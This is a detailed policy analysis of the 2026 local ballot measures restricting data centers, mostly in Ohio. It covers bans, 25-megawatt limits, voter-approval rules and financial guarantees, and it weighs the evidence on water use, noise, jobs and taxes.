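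This gives local officials the power to refuse data centers but doesn't oblige them to use it, so the outcome depends on who is in office. Voters in Sprigg Township granted the township zoning power on November 3. On November 30, residents asked the elected trustees to use it for a moratorium on data centers, and after heated comments the trustees declined, according to DeLancey (2026), in *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*. In St. Clair Township, by contrast, the boards used their zoning powers against a data center campus a week after the election.

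The vote in Adams County may still matter later. If a developer needs a rezoning and the trustees approve it, Ohio law lets township residents petition for a referendum on that decision, an option they would not have without zoning. However, a site already zoned for heavy industry might not need a rezoning. Voters can also repeal township zoning at a later election, which would remove this protection.

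### Voter approval in Grove City and Janesville

A voter-approval requirement leaves data centers legal but moves the final decision from the council to the public. Janesville, Wisconsin, and the Columbus suburb of Grove City both adopted one, but the conditions that trigger a vote are very different in each city.

Grove City's Issue 28 requires a citywide vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres, uses more than 20 MW of electricity (enough for about 16,000 homes) or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day (roughly what 1,700 households use). It also sets community-impact standards that the city can enforce.

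The campaign began over land outside the city. An organizer said on the podcast The Grove Guys that a trustee of neighboring Pleasant Township had told him Grove City was going to annex more than 200 acres for a data center. The trustee had written to the county commissioners asking them to refuse the annexation, and a local couple were already collecting signatures to show the city council that residents objected. Their petition could only express an opinion, but the later charter amendment changed the law. According to *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development* (Geniusz, 2026), the developer, Headwaters, wants to build a campus of at least six server warehouses.

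Opponents of the amendment argued that it could hurt growth unrelated to data centers, and there is some evidence for this. A data center would normally reach the 20 MW electricity limit long before it covered 50 acres. At the density planned for Monterey Park, about 230 watts per square foot, it would do so with only 87,000 square feet of floor space, or two acres. The acreage limit is more likely to affect warehouses, factories and large housing developments, most of which use far less power for their size.

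The breadth of Issue 28 appears to be a side effect, since Geniusz's *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments* (2026) describes the measure as designed to thwart data centers. The measure is in the charter, so the council cannot repeal it without another public vote. A developer can still build a data center below all three limits, or try to persuade voters to approve a larger one.

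Janesville's measure applies only to the undeveloped part of the site where General Motors ran an assembly plant from 1919 to 2008, but it covers any project there that costs more than $450 million, not just data centers. The city owns the land, and without a vote it may not "lease, sell, transfer, or approve development" of the site for such a project, according to Ballotpedia's summary.

The developer Viridian Partners prompted the initiative by proposing an 800 MW campus, which it estimated would cost $8 billion, almost 18 times the threshold. If a smaller data center cost the same $10 million per megawatt, a developer could build about 45 MW on the site without a vote. That is nearly twice the limit in Trenton, although a developer who wanted a large campus might see little point in building one that size.

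If voters reject a plan for the site, another can be proposed, but any new development plan or agreement would need its own referendum, according to Ballotpedia (2026). The rule does not restrict data centers elsewhere in Janesville. For two years after voters adopt an ordinance by initiative, Wisconsin law prohibits a council from repealing or amending it without voter approval. After that, the council could act by itself.

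A voter-approval rule may work much like a ban. Given how most of the 2026 votes went, a developer might not want to spend a year on plans and then risk them on an election. But unlike a ban, the rule gives companies a reason to offer a town better terms, and Clarksville's December vote shows that a developer can win.

### A financial guarantee in Perry, Ohio

The village of Perry, in Lake County near Cleveland, passed the only measure that requires a financial guarantee from developers. Under Issue 16, developers of hyperscale data centers who seek certain tax incentives must promise a certain amount of local tax revenue and provide a bond that backs up the promise if the money does not arrive. More than 87% of voters were in favor.

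The village had a particular project in mind. In July 2024, an affiliate of the developer Province Group agreed to buy 163 acres from the village for $8.4 million. The affiliate later agreed to buy 22 acres from Perry Township and 30 acres from a joint economic development district, according to News 5 Cleveland. The three deals totaled 215 acres and almost $12 million.

Perry Village residents had already voted in November 2025 on an ordinance to "add Data Center Campuses" to the permitted uses in the village's industrial district (Lake County, *Issues for November 4 2025*, 2025). The village was still interested in the project after the vote. Its April 2026 presentation, *CRA and Community Benefits* (2026), promoted more than $12 million from land sales and 200 data center jobs paying at least $80,000 a year. It also said that local agencies severely needed funding and that the property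 had been on the market for many years without any real offers.

The "CRA" in the title is a Community Reinvestment Area, a zone in which Ohio communities can exempt new construction from property tax for a number of years. The village created its own in 2017. Residents might want a bond because the community gives up tax revenue at the start and counts on jobs and other payments later, and the village promised the 200 jobs only "at full build out." If the developer stops after one of several planned buildings, the community will already have granted the exemption but may never receive much of the benefit.

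Issue 16 requires a bond only from developers who receive tax incentives for hyperscale data centers. It does not limit how many data centers Perry can have, how much power they use or where they go. Village officials would presumably check for the bond when they negotiate the incentives. Changing the rule would require another vote if it is a charter provision, but the council might be able to amend it if it is an ordinary ordinance.

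Perry's guarantee is probably the mildest of the binding rules, and it won a larger share of the vote than Upper Sandusky's ban or Trenton's limit. But Harwood's voters rejected a moderate measure, so Perry's result may not mean that voters prefer moderate measures. Unlike the rule proposed in Harwood, Perry's guarantee could still affect a pending deal.

### Advisory statements of opposition

Two Illinois communities approved advisory questions opposing data centers. According to Trapnell's description, one backed a moratorium on large data centers and the other backed restrictions. Neither result is binding, so officials have no new rule to enforce and developers have none to overturn. Such a vote may still influence board members who want to be reelected, as voters in Wrightstown hoped.

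### Restricting data centers by voting no

Voters also rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. Six of these votes were binding: those in Wilmington and Ashville, Ohio, and Question 1 in Boulder City, Nevada. The Boulder City result affects only land in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area. Developers still need the permission that voters refused to use that desert site, and the council could ask voters again at a later election.

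A no vote sets no new rule, so opponents may have to organize again when a developer returns with a different plan. If voters pass a ban instead, supporters of data centers have to campaign to remove it.

The other seven no votes were advisory. The five Illinois questions asked voters either to support AI data centers or to permit new facilities, and the New Jersey question also asked for support. An advisory no is harder to interpret than a yes to a moratorium, because someone who would accept a data center on good terms might still decline to endorse data centers in general, and that vote would count as restrictive. The two Illinois questions that asked directly about limits are better evidence that residents wanted their officials to act.

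### How the measures compare

The table covers all 40 restrictive results. "Permanent" means the rule has no end date, although voters or officials may be able to change it.

| Kind of result | Number | Binding force | Duration | Route of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Binding on all data centers the law defines | Permanent | Another public vote for a charter amendment, and usually in California |
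| Partial ban | 12 | Binding above a size limit or outside narrow exceptions | Permanent | Another public vote if the ban is in a charter; otherwise depends on state law |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Binding on permits | 180 days, with possible extensions | Expires without any action |
| Zoning measure | 2 | Binding, but allows data centers on suitably zoned land | Permanent | Trustees can rezone a site; voters can end zoning |
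| Voter-approval requirement | 2 | Binding above set thresholds | Permanent | Public vote in Grove City; public vote in Janesville, or the council after two years |
| Financial guarantee | 1 | Binding on hyperscale developers who seek certain tax incentives | Permanent | Council or public vote, depending on the rule's legal form |
| Advisory opposition | 2 | None | No legal effect | Nothing to repeal |
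| Binding proposal defeated | 6 | Blocks that proposal only | Until a new proposal succeeds | New application, council decision or ballot question |
| Advisory support defeated | 7 | None | No legal effect | Nothing to repeal |

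## Why were half of the measures in Ohio?

Ohio had 21 of the 41 November measures and 18 of the 38 places that voted, far more than any other state.

### Land, power and tax breaks

Technology companies began building data centers in Ohio more than a decade ago. Cheap and plentiful land, the state's energy infrastructure and generous tax breaks attracted them, according to NPR's *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (2026). Early projects caused little controversy, partly because they were smaller and weren't built for AI. The state now has more than 200 operating data centers and ranks fifth in the country by number of projects, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Companies plan to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure there by 2030.

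Ohio's main state tax break for data centers is an exemption from sales and use tax. When lawmakers tried to end the exemption for building materials in the 2026–2027 budget, Governor Mike DeWine overruled them. By May 2026 the politics had changed, and the state froze the tax break for new construction. According to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026), the governor told reporters in August that the freeze would last until he left office, so his successor will have to decide what to do with it.

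Having many data centers does not by itself produce many ballot measures. Illinois also has more than 200, according to Trapnell, but it had only a third as many measures as Ohio, and all of them were advisory. Virginia has more data centers than any other state but had no measures.

### What Ohio residents can do by petition

A better explanation is that Ohioans have unusually strong powers to write local law. Since 1912, the state constitution has given residents of cities and villages the right to propose ordinances and to challenge the ones their councils pass. If the city or village has a charter, they can also propose amendments to it. They need signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast at the last regular municipal election, so 200 signatures are enough in a town where 2,000 people voted. Those elections take place in odd-numbered years, when turnout is usually low, so the number needed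 is often small.

In Illinois, by contrast, residents can put an advisory question on a local ballot fairly easily, but state law allows binding questions only on particular subjects. Most Virginians have no right to petition for a vote on a local zoning decision.

Ohio's townships, which govern the land outside cities and villages, do not have charters of this kind. Their residents mostly have to persuade the elected trustees to restrict data centers, and many have succeeded. In June, Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026) reported that nearly 20 Ohio communities had moratoriums. By mid-September, more than 125 did. The counting methods may differ, but much of the increase must be real, so the 18 places with a vote in November were a small part of the opposition in the state.

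### The proposed state amendment

The statewide campaign began in Brown and Adams, two rural counties in southwest Ohio. Property records showed that a data center developer had bought 1,000 acres of farmland and woods in Mt. Orab, a Brown County village of 4,300 people, in 2024 and 2025. Nick Owens, an attorney who lives nearby, tried to find out what the developer planned to build, but learned little because of nondisclosure agreements. While looking into it, he met another local attorney and a real estate agent who were also alarmed. They recruited volunteers in nearly all of Ohio's 88 counties and called the group Conserve Ohio.

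The volunteers proposed an amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit building any data center with a total power demand above 25 MW. Henry pointed out in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that this would rule out most modern data centers. An ordinary state law would have been easier to put forward, but the legislature could have repealed it.

Attorney General Dave Yost approved the petition for circulation on March 26, 2026. The Ohio Ballot Board then voted unanimously to treat the proposal as one amendment rather than several. Splitting it would have at least doubled the signatures the group needed, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle*. Nikki Gerber, an organizer from Adams County, said the group had never done anything like this before.

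To get its proposal on the November ballot, the group needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1, from at least half of the state's counties. Volunteers had about three months left, so they would have had to collect roughly 4,600 a day. By late June they had 76,626, or about 18% of their goal, and the totals varied greatly between counties. In Trumbull County, in the northeast, they had 1,087 of the 7,388 signatures they wanted. In nearby Columbiana County they had 59 of 3,600. Nine communities in that part of Ohio had already adopted moratoriums, so the low totals there probably reflect a shortage of volunteers more than residents' views.

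Conserve Ohio said that July 1 had been its "best case scenario" and that it would aim for the November 2027 ballot instead. Volunteers kept collecting signatures through the fall. One of them, Linda Moodie, asked parents to sign at a Halloween event in the Cincinnati suburb of Fairfield.

The 2027 deadline may also be hard to meet. At the pace of the first few months, the group would need more than a year to reach 413,487 signatures, which would bring it close to the summer deadline with little allowance for invalid ones. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reported that record turnout in November had made the group's task harder. The number of signatures required is 10% of the votes cast in the most recent election for governor, so the higher turnout raised it.

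### From the state to the towns

The legislature also failed to pass limits in June. Lawmakers considered a last-minute version of House Bill 646 that would have created a separate class of electricity rates for data centers, capped local property tax abatements at 50% and regulated water use and discharges. Negotiations collapsed when House members objected to extending the sales tax break, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Because both the bill and the amendment had stalled, residents who wanted new limits in 2026 had to get them locally.

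Conserve Ohio was behind initiatives in ten communities that fall, according to NPR. Each proposed to amend a local charter to prohibit large data centers. The VW Independent counted nine, possibly because one measure did not closely follow the group's statewide text.

An existing text made these campaigns much easier to start. Residents of a small city could copy wording that attorneys had already worked on and spend their time collecting signatures. But they may also have copied any legal mistakes in it.

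Organizing in Upper Sandusky went quickly. In June, Angela Huffman, a farmer who runs the watchdog group Farm Action, read in a newspaper that a company had proposed a data center about ten miles from her farm. She and other organizers then had to collect enough signatures in time for the November election. Huffman said people already knew about data centers and were worried about them, so the main difficulty was meeting enough voters. *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (Martinez-Smiley, 2026) reports that Urbana residents pressed the city for a moratorium at a public meeting before voters approved a ban.

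The group's work accounts for much of Ohio's lead over other states. Without its ten initiatives, and counting Wilmington once, Ohio would have had eight measures, about as many as Illinois. This comparison probably overstates the group's importance, since some of the ten communities might have written their own measures, as Grove City did. Mt. Orab, where the campaign started, had no measure on the November ballot.

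### Wilmington

Wilmington is the county seat of Clinton County, also in southwest Ohio. The city rezoned four parcels from rural residential use to light industry for the proposed $6 billion data center. A group called Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development organized a referendum to overturn the rezoning.

This needed far more signatures than a charter amendment usually does. The group had to collect 1,122, equal to 35% of the city's voters in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia. On March 20 it filed 1,529, nearly half the number of people who had voted in that election (about 3,200).

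The petition also delayed the project. Under Ohio law, an ordinance that faces a valid referendum petition cannot take effect unless voters approve it, so the developer could not use the new zoning between the spring and November.

The city had already approved rezoning the land when residents petitioned to put the decision to a vote. The VW Independent wrote, incorrectly, that city leaders had asked voters to rezone it. Voters could decide on each of the four parcels separately, but roughly 80% voted against the new zoning on all four. They seem to have treated the four questions as a single one about the data center. The land keeps its rural residential zoning, which does not allow the project.

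### Ashville

Ashville is a village in Pickaway County, south of Columbus. The term summary that its voters rejected was a list of the main points the village and EdgeConneX expected to put in a contract.

Rogelberg described this as a vote to block "entirely" a campus already under construction. Ballotpedia describes the measure more narrowly, and is probably more accurate. Rejecting the terms prevents the village from basing an agreement on them, but it may not stop a company from building where it already has permission. The site is north of the village, so the village may have limited control over it. Whether the vote stops the campus would depend on what EdgeConneX still needs from Ashville, such as water or sewer service.

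The Ashville result is an exception to the pattern in Harwood and Clarksville, because voters took the restrictive side even though construction had begun there too. One possible reason is that Ashville's question was about a deal with the data center company itself, while Harwood's was about a review process for later projects.

### The 21 results

The restrictive side won all 21 measures. The table combines Rogelberg's list of places with results from The VW Independent, Trapnell and Knobel. "Oregon" here is a city near Toledo, Ohio, not the state. Percentages are for the restrictive side and appear only where news reports gave them.

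| Place | County | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashville | Pickaway | Terms for talks with EdgeConneX | Rejected |
| Conneaut | Ashtabula | Ban above 25 MW | Approved |
| Defiance | Defiance | Ban above 25 MW | Approved |
| Granville | Licking | Ban | Approved |
| Grove City | Franklin | Public vote on large developments | Approved |
| Hubbard | Trumbull | Ban | Approved |
| Monroe Township | Adams | Zoning | Approved |
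| Monroeville | Huron | Advisory question in favor of data centers (inferred) | Rejected |
| Oregon | Lucas | Ban above 25 MW | Approved |
| Pataskala | Licking | Ban on large data centers | Approved |
| Perry | Lake | Financial guarantee and noise limits for developers seeking tax breaks | Approved, more than 87% |
| Piqua | Miami | Ban | Approved, about 2 to 1 |
| Sprigg Township | Adams | Zoning | Approved |
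| Sunbury | Delaware | Ban at 25 MW or more | Approved |
| Trenton | Butler | Ban above 25 MW | Approved, 80% |
| Upper Sandusky | Wyandot | Ban | Approved, nearly 77% |
| Urbana | Champaign | Ban | Approved |
| Wilmington | Clinton | Four referendums on rezoning, one per parcel | All four rezonings rejected, about 80% each |

The entry for Monroeville is a deduction. Rogelberg included the village among 13 places voting on bans or heavy restrictions. Bonatesta counted 11 full or partial bans in Ohio, and other reports identify those 11 places. Grove City, with its voter-approval rule, is the 12th. Monroeville is therefore the only place that could have had Ohio's one advisory question, which was among the measures that favored data centers, according to Bonatesta's totals.

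The 18 places are in 16 counties, from Lake Erie to the Ohio River. Five are around Columbus, and most of the others are small cities and villages far from one another. A statewide network of volunteers could have produced this pattern, but communities copying their neighbors would not have.

### The case against the restrictions

Ohio's business groups mostly pointed to the money that data centers bring to the state. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation found that the industry contributed more than $1 billion in state and local taxes in 2024, but only $260 million of that was direct. The rest presumably came from suppliers and from workers spending their wages, and is much harder to measure.

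*Voters pushed back on data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that a week after the election, Ohio's largest business organization announced a report estimating that the industry contributed more than $9 billion to the state's gross domestic product in the previous year. That is about 1% of the state's economy, a substantial amount for one industry. But gross domestic product measures the value of what the whole state produces, and a town next to a data center may receive little of it.

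These figures make a stronger case against letting each town decide for itself. A town that refuses a data center avoids the noise and keeps its farmland, while the rest of Ohio loses part of the tax revenue. The town's voters have little reason to consider that loss.

WYSU expected construction unions to join business groups in opposing the state amendment. Building a campus takes far more workers than running one, so these unions have more to lose than most from a halt to construction. A statewide limit would also be worse for them than a local ban, which can move the work elsewhere in Ohio.

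State officials generally preferred regulating data centers to banning them. Candidates for statewide office told voters they understood the concerns about data centers but did not support the sweeping moratorium that opponents wanted. After House Bill 646 stalled, State Senator Brian Chavez, a Republican, said that decades-long commitments limited what the legislature could do. That may explain the limits on regulating projects that already have agreements with the state, but not why lawmakers could not set rules for new ones. After the election, Conserve Ohio urged lawmakers to pass a 12-month moratorium on all data center development before the end of the year.

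Owens rejected the argument that tax revenue justified data centers, asking whether extra money for schools was worth a constant hum and more pollution. He told NPR that old industrial sites away from homes would be "the prime places" for them, but admitted that there might not be enough such sites and that farmland was cheaper and easier to build on. The 25 MW limit in the proposed amendment would also apply to data centers on old industrial sites.

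## What did Piqua vote for, and how does a 25-megawatt limit work?

On November 3, voters in Piqua, Ohio, restricted data centers and removed three of their five city commissioners, including the mayor. Piqua has about 20,000 people and lies north of Dayton. Residents were fighting a data center that Meta, Facebook's owner, wanted to build on fields along Farrington Road.

### How the project won approval

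In May 2024, the city commission voted 4 to 0 to make data centers a permitted use on land zoned for heavy industry. Nobody from the public commented. During 2025, the city annexed about 360 acres from neighboring Washington Township and zoned land there for heavy industry. When the project came up in November 2025, opponents had no new rezoning to petition against.

The plan was for two buildings of 350,000 square feet each on 607 acres, at a cost of about $1 billion. The developer was a company called J5, and city officials had signed nondisclosure agreements that kept them from saying who was behind it. On November 3, 2025, exactly a year before the special election, the commission voted 4 to 0 to sign agreements with J5. It also exempted the project from property tax in return for fixed payments starting at $735,000 a year for each building. The commission passed the tax ordinance as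 an emergency measure, and Ohio law generally doesn't allow referendums on those.

In April 2026 the investigative outlet Hunterbrook traced J5 to Meta through a Nevada corporate filing that listed an address at Meta's headquarters. The city first named Meta in August, when it announced that the company had pledged $8 million for emergency equipment and staff, according to the Dayton broadcaster WHIO. Meta also promised a $1 billion "direct investment" in the region if the project went ahead.

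Piqua's city-run electric system could not supply a customer as large as the data center, so the project would buy power from the utility AES Ohio under an agreement that the commission had to approve. WHIO reported that dozens of residents urged the commission to reject the agreement and that some feared higher power bills. The commission approved it in August. Vice Mayor Frank DeBrosse said, "our city has yearned for someone to take a chance on us."

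### The campaign and the recall

The online petition *Save Piqua! Stop the data center* raised concerns about pollution of the Great Miami River and noise in nearby neighborhoods. It had more than 2,500 signatures by April, but it has no legal force. WHIO reported that a citizens' group, Save Piqua, planned to sue, saying the city had not adequately heard its members before approving the project. The group's leader, Alisha Lange, told WHIO that Meta's $8 million was not a gift and that the company was covering "their own liability."

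By the time Meta made its offer, Save Piqua had already submitted petitions to restrict data centers and to recall city officials. The recall was harder because the city charter requires signatures from 1,250 registered voters within 30 days, about a tenth of the 12,479 people registered in 2023, according to Baird's figures in Miami Valley Today. A charter amendment would have needed only about 500 signatures, if turnout in 2025 was close to turnout in 2023.

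WHIO's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua* (2026) reported that some voters had forced the special election because they were upset about how the commission handled the project. The recall supports this, since a restriction on data centers would have satisfied people who objected only to the building. Mayor Jim Vetter had won reelection in 2023 with 65% of the vote and had more than a year left in his term.

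Ali (2026) reports in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* that voters chose "overwhelmingly" to recall the three commissioners. The data center measure passed by about two to one, a smaller margin than in Trenton, Upper Sandusky, Perry or Wilmington, perhaps because some residents wanted the money Meta had offered. People also had to take an extra step to vote in the special election (Mobley, 2026, *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*), so residents with no strong opinion may have skipped it.

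### A ban or a size limit?

News reports differ on what the measure does. Trapnell listed Piqua among five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, and Ali also described a prohibition on data center development. But WHIO's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026) described the measure as "size regulations" for the Meta project.

The other evidence suggests that Piqua's measure is a full ban, though only the ballot text can settle this. Bonatesta counted three full bans in Ohio, so two of Trapnell's five should be partial. Granville's is probably one, because the Reporting Project's *Heath rejects petitions to put a data center ban* likens its petition to one in neighboring Heath that would have banned data centers larger than 25 MW. Urbana's is probably the other, because its amendment prohibits hyperscale data centers, according to WYSO's *Two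 Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026). That would leave Hubbard, Upper Sandusky and Piqua as the three full bans.

This deduction depends on Ballotpedia having classified the measures correctly, which is hard to do. The Heath petition, for example, was titled "Prohibition of a Data Center" even though it had a 25 MW threshold.

Piqua's measure may also limit building size. WHIO reported that the statewide petition that first used the 25 MW limit also required buildings to be under 5,000 square feet, although other reports mention only the power limit. If Piqua's measure includes both limits, it restricts size so tightly that hardly any commercial data center could comply. At the density planned for Monterey Park, a 5,000-square-foot building would draw only a little over 1 MW.

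The distinction hardly matters for Meta's plan. At that density, its two buildings would draw about 160 MW, more than six times the 25 MW limit, though this is an estimate from floor area and AI buildings can be much denser. The distinction matters more for a small company that wants to rent out server space in Piqua, because only a full ban would prevent that. Whether either rule could stop a project that already has signed agreements is a separate legal question.

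### What counts toward 25 megawatts

The statewide proposal limits a data center's "aggregate power demand," according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*. "Aggregate" most naturally means the whole site's total, including cooling and lights. Developers often advertise only the power available to the servers. Cooling and other equipment can add a tenth to a half to that figure, so a data center with 25 MW of servers would be over the limit.

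Wilson (2026), in *Grassroots Group Pushes Statewide Ban on Large-Scale Data Centers*, writes that the 25-megawatt limit applies to "monthly demand or peak load." Some reports instead describe it as 25 megawatts "per month," which is confusing because a megawatt is already a rate. Utilities commonly measure a large customer's monthly demand as its highest average use over any 15 or 30 minutes that month. By that measure, a data center that averages 22 MW would exceed the limit if cooling raised its use to 26 MW on one hot afternoon.

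A developer might try to avoid the limit by using a private power plant, like the one Smartland planned in Upper Sandusky. A rule that counted only grid purchases would miss that power, but the Johnstown petition counts power from any energy source, according to The Reporting Project. Backup generators should not raise the total, because they replace grid power during an outage without increasing what the servers use. They would count under a rule based on the capacity of installed equipment, but these measures limit demand.

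Splitting a campus into smaller units is a more serious loophole. "Aggregate" suggests that a city should add the buildings together, but it leaves unclear when two buildings belong to the same data center. If two companies with the same owner built 24 MW data centers on adjacent lots, a city would have to show that the two were really one project. That could be difficult if the owner were as well hidden as Meta was behind J5. The Mandan petition deals with this more directly by counting several data centers together.

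Splitting also becomes impractical for the largest projects. An 800 MW campus would need at least 32 separate units, which a city would easily recognize as parts of a single project.

The summaries of these measures do not specify who would measure a data center's demand. Because the measures prohibit construction, a city has to decide before there is a meter to read, presumably based on the developer's application and the amount of power the developer has requested from the utility. Once the data center was running, the utility's meter would show the actual demand, but in Piqua, AES Ohio would have had those readings, not the city. A data center could also open at 20 MW and exceed 25 MW a few years later, after its owner installs more powerful chips in the same building. It is unclear what a city could do then under a rule about construction.

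### How much electricity is 25 megawatts?

A data center that drew 25 MW every hour of the year would use 25 × 8,760, or 219,000 megawatt-hours. The average American household uses around 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, so that much electricity would supply about 20,000 homes, more than twice as many as there are in Piqua. The organizers estimated roughly 25,000 homes, according to WOWO's *Conserve Ohio Pushes Ballot Initiative to Cap Data Centers at 25 Megawatts*. They probably rounded a home's average use down to one kilowatt.

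The table compares the 25-megawatt limit with several projects. Data centers do not run at their peak all the time, so the annual figures are maximums.

| Project | Peak demand (MW) | Electricity per year (megawatt-hours) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batavia, Illinois | 20 | 175,000 | 0.8 |
| The 25 MW limit | 25 | 219,000 | 1 |
| Monterey Park, California | 50 | 438,000 | 2 |
| Piqua, Ohio (estimate) | 160 | 1.4 million | 6.4 |
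| Trenton, Ohio | 250 | 2.2 million | 10 |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | 800 | 7 million | 32 |
| Meta's campus in Alberta, Canada | 1,000 | 8.8 million | 40 |

The Trenton figure is for the planned data center that prompted the petition covered in WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). *Meta announces its first data center in Canada* (Collins, 2026) put the cost of the Alberta campus at about $9 billion and the expected number of permanent jobs at about 300.

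Batavia's data center is the only one in the table that would be legal under the limit, but many facilities not listed there would be too. A large hospital typically draws a few megawatts for the whole site, and its servers use only part of that. Universities in Massachusetts share a roughly 15 MW research computing center in Holyoke. Older commercial data centers, where local companies rent space, are often even smaller.

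### The case for 25 megawatts and the case against it

Supporters of the limit can point to Batavia as evidence that it leaves room for useful data centers. City officials there expected about $2.3 million a year in new electric utility revenue and $800,000 in property tax, according to Shaw Local (2025). But the project also needed $18 million of electrical work outside the site, so a data center below the limit may still require substantial work on a town's grid.

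A power limit is also easier to apply than a ban on "AI data centers" or "hyperscale" ones. A planning office can't easily tell what software a company will run, and the company may change it later, but a developer has to tell the utility how much power it wants. The petition's organizers may have borrowed the 25 MW threshold from AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, which has had special contract terms for new data centers above that size since 2025.

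Electricity use is only a rough guide to the harm a data center does to its neighbors. Margo Mayberry, who led the Heath petition, complained about constant humming and damage to people's wells. The limit would allow a 24 MW data center with loud fans close to houses but prohibit a quiet 100 MW one on an old factory site. Rules on noise and water would address her complaints more directly. The limit also leaves less room for negotiation than Grove City's voter-approval rule does.

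The most common objection is that the limit is really a ban. This is true for the kind of data center developers want to build in these towns, since the projects that provoked the petitions were many times over the limit.

Calling the limit a ban on AI is less accurate. A high-end AI chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a 25 MW data center could hold around 12,000 of them. That is far too few to train the largest new models, but enough to answer questions for a great many users. Companies could in principle serve those users from small sites around Ohio, but they have mostly chosen large campuses because building one substation and one cooling system for many buildings is cheaper than building separate ones in every town.

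## What did the two sides say about water, noise, land, jobs and taxes?

Whalen reported that, besides energy costs, opponents objected to water use, noise, pollution and the loss of farmland. Many also complained that officials had made decisions in secret. Supporters mostly talked about jobs and tax revenue. The evidence of secrecy is strong, and so is the evidence that large data centers create few permanent jobs. Water use, noise and air pollution depend heavily on the site and its equipment. There is little support for claims that inaudible sound from data centers makes people ill, or that data centers threaten the country's total supply of water or farmland.

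### Water

Many data centers evaporate water to get rid of heat, and the power plants that supply them often use water for cooling too. Nobody has accurate national figures for this water use, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, partly because no national body collects data from individual sites.

The available estimates of how much water data centers use for cooling are fairly close. According to Latitude Media, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers consumed 17 billion gallons on site in 2023. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes an estimate by two Harvard researchers that 472 large data centers use about 79 billion gallons a year, including about 20 billion for cooling.

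The estimates for power plants are much further apart. Berkeley Lab's figure is 12 times its on-site figure, while the Harvard figure is about three times its own. Hydroelectric dams may explain part of the gap. Their reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation, and some researchers count that loss as water used to generate electricity. Others leave it out because the reservoir would lose about as much water without the data center.

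Cooling design changes both figures. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) modeled a data center in Oakland County, Michigan, with 200 MW of computing equipment. A water-cooled chiller removes heat by evaporating water. An air-cooled chiller uses fans instead, which takes more electricity. A hybrid system uses outside air when the weather is cool and dry enough, and water the rest of the time.

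| Cooling system | Water on site (million gallons a year) | Water at power plants (million gallons a year) | Electricity (million megawatt-hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled | 1,700 | 1,180 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 850 | 1,050 | 2.8 |
| Air-cooled | 55 | 1,560 | 4.1 |

Switching from water cooling to air cooling reduced on-site water use by 97%, from about 4.7 million gallons a day to 150,000. But electricity use rose by 32%, and so did water use at power plants, so total water use fell by 44%. A developer who promises to use almost no water may therefore be right about the town, even though water use rises near a power plant elsewhere in the state. Both on-site figures are probably high for a new hyperscale building, because Alston and colleagues chose the least efficient values in the published range.

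The industry's main reply is that the water problem is small and solvable. ITIF argued that designs that use almost no water on site already exist and cost only a little more. According to a document on the Nevada Legislature's website, data centers used about 0.2% of the nation's freshwater in 2023, and those in Arizona use less water than the state's golf courses.

These comparisons are fair answers to a claim about the whole country, but a town depends on its local water supply. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examines water use on the hottest days, reports that a data center's highest daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. A water system needs enough pipes and treatment capacity to meet that peak. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, which might have used up the county's entire surplus.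 "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said.

Developers can sometimes pay to expand a town's water supply. A Wisconsin town had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare when a developer asked for 1.2 million, and the developer paid more than $100 million for the upgrades. But new supplies can take many years. Han and colleagues describe a project for one Indiana district costing more than $1 billion that should take about six years.

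Residents also worry about their own wells, as Margo Mayberry did in Heath, Ohio. This complaint is harder to support in general, because data centers rarely pump their own groundwater for cooling. But the public system that supplies a data center may draw on the same groundwater as nearby wells, so the risk to those wells depends on local geology.

### Noise

Cooling fans and chillers run day and night. Backup generators are much louder but normally run only during tests and power cuts. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, collected noise measurements from several sources, in decibels adjusted for human hearing (dBA).

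| Source of noise | Level (dBA) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in Virginia | 40–59 | Nearby communities |
| Diesel generators, 125 to 2,000 kilowatts | 86–99 | 7 meters away |
| Gas turbines, one to three units | 68–82 | 300 to 380 meters away |

The Virginia figures come from a 2024 review by the state legislature's auditors. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, used them to argue that data centers are about as loud as a library or a conversation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Centers are Not that Loud, Taxpayer Groups Finds* (2026).

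The comparison to a conversation is accurate, but data center noise can continue all night near people's homes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used an average of 55 dBA as the level at which outdoor noise starts to annoy people and interfere with their activities. This average adds 10 decibels to any sound at night, so a steady sound averages about 6 decibels higher than its meter reading. A constant hum of 49 dBA, about the middle of the Virginia range, is therefore enough to reach the EPA's level.

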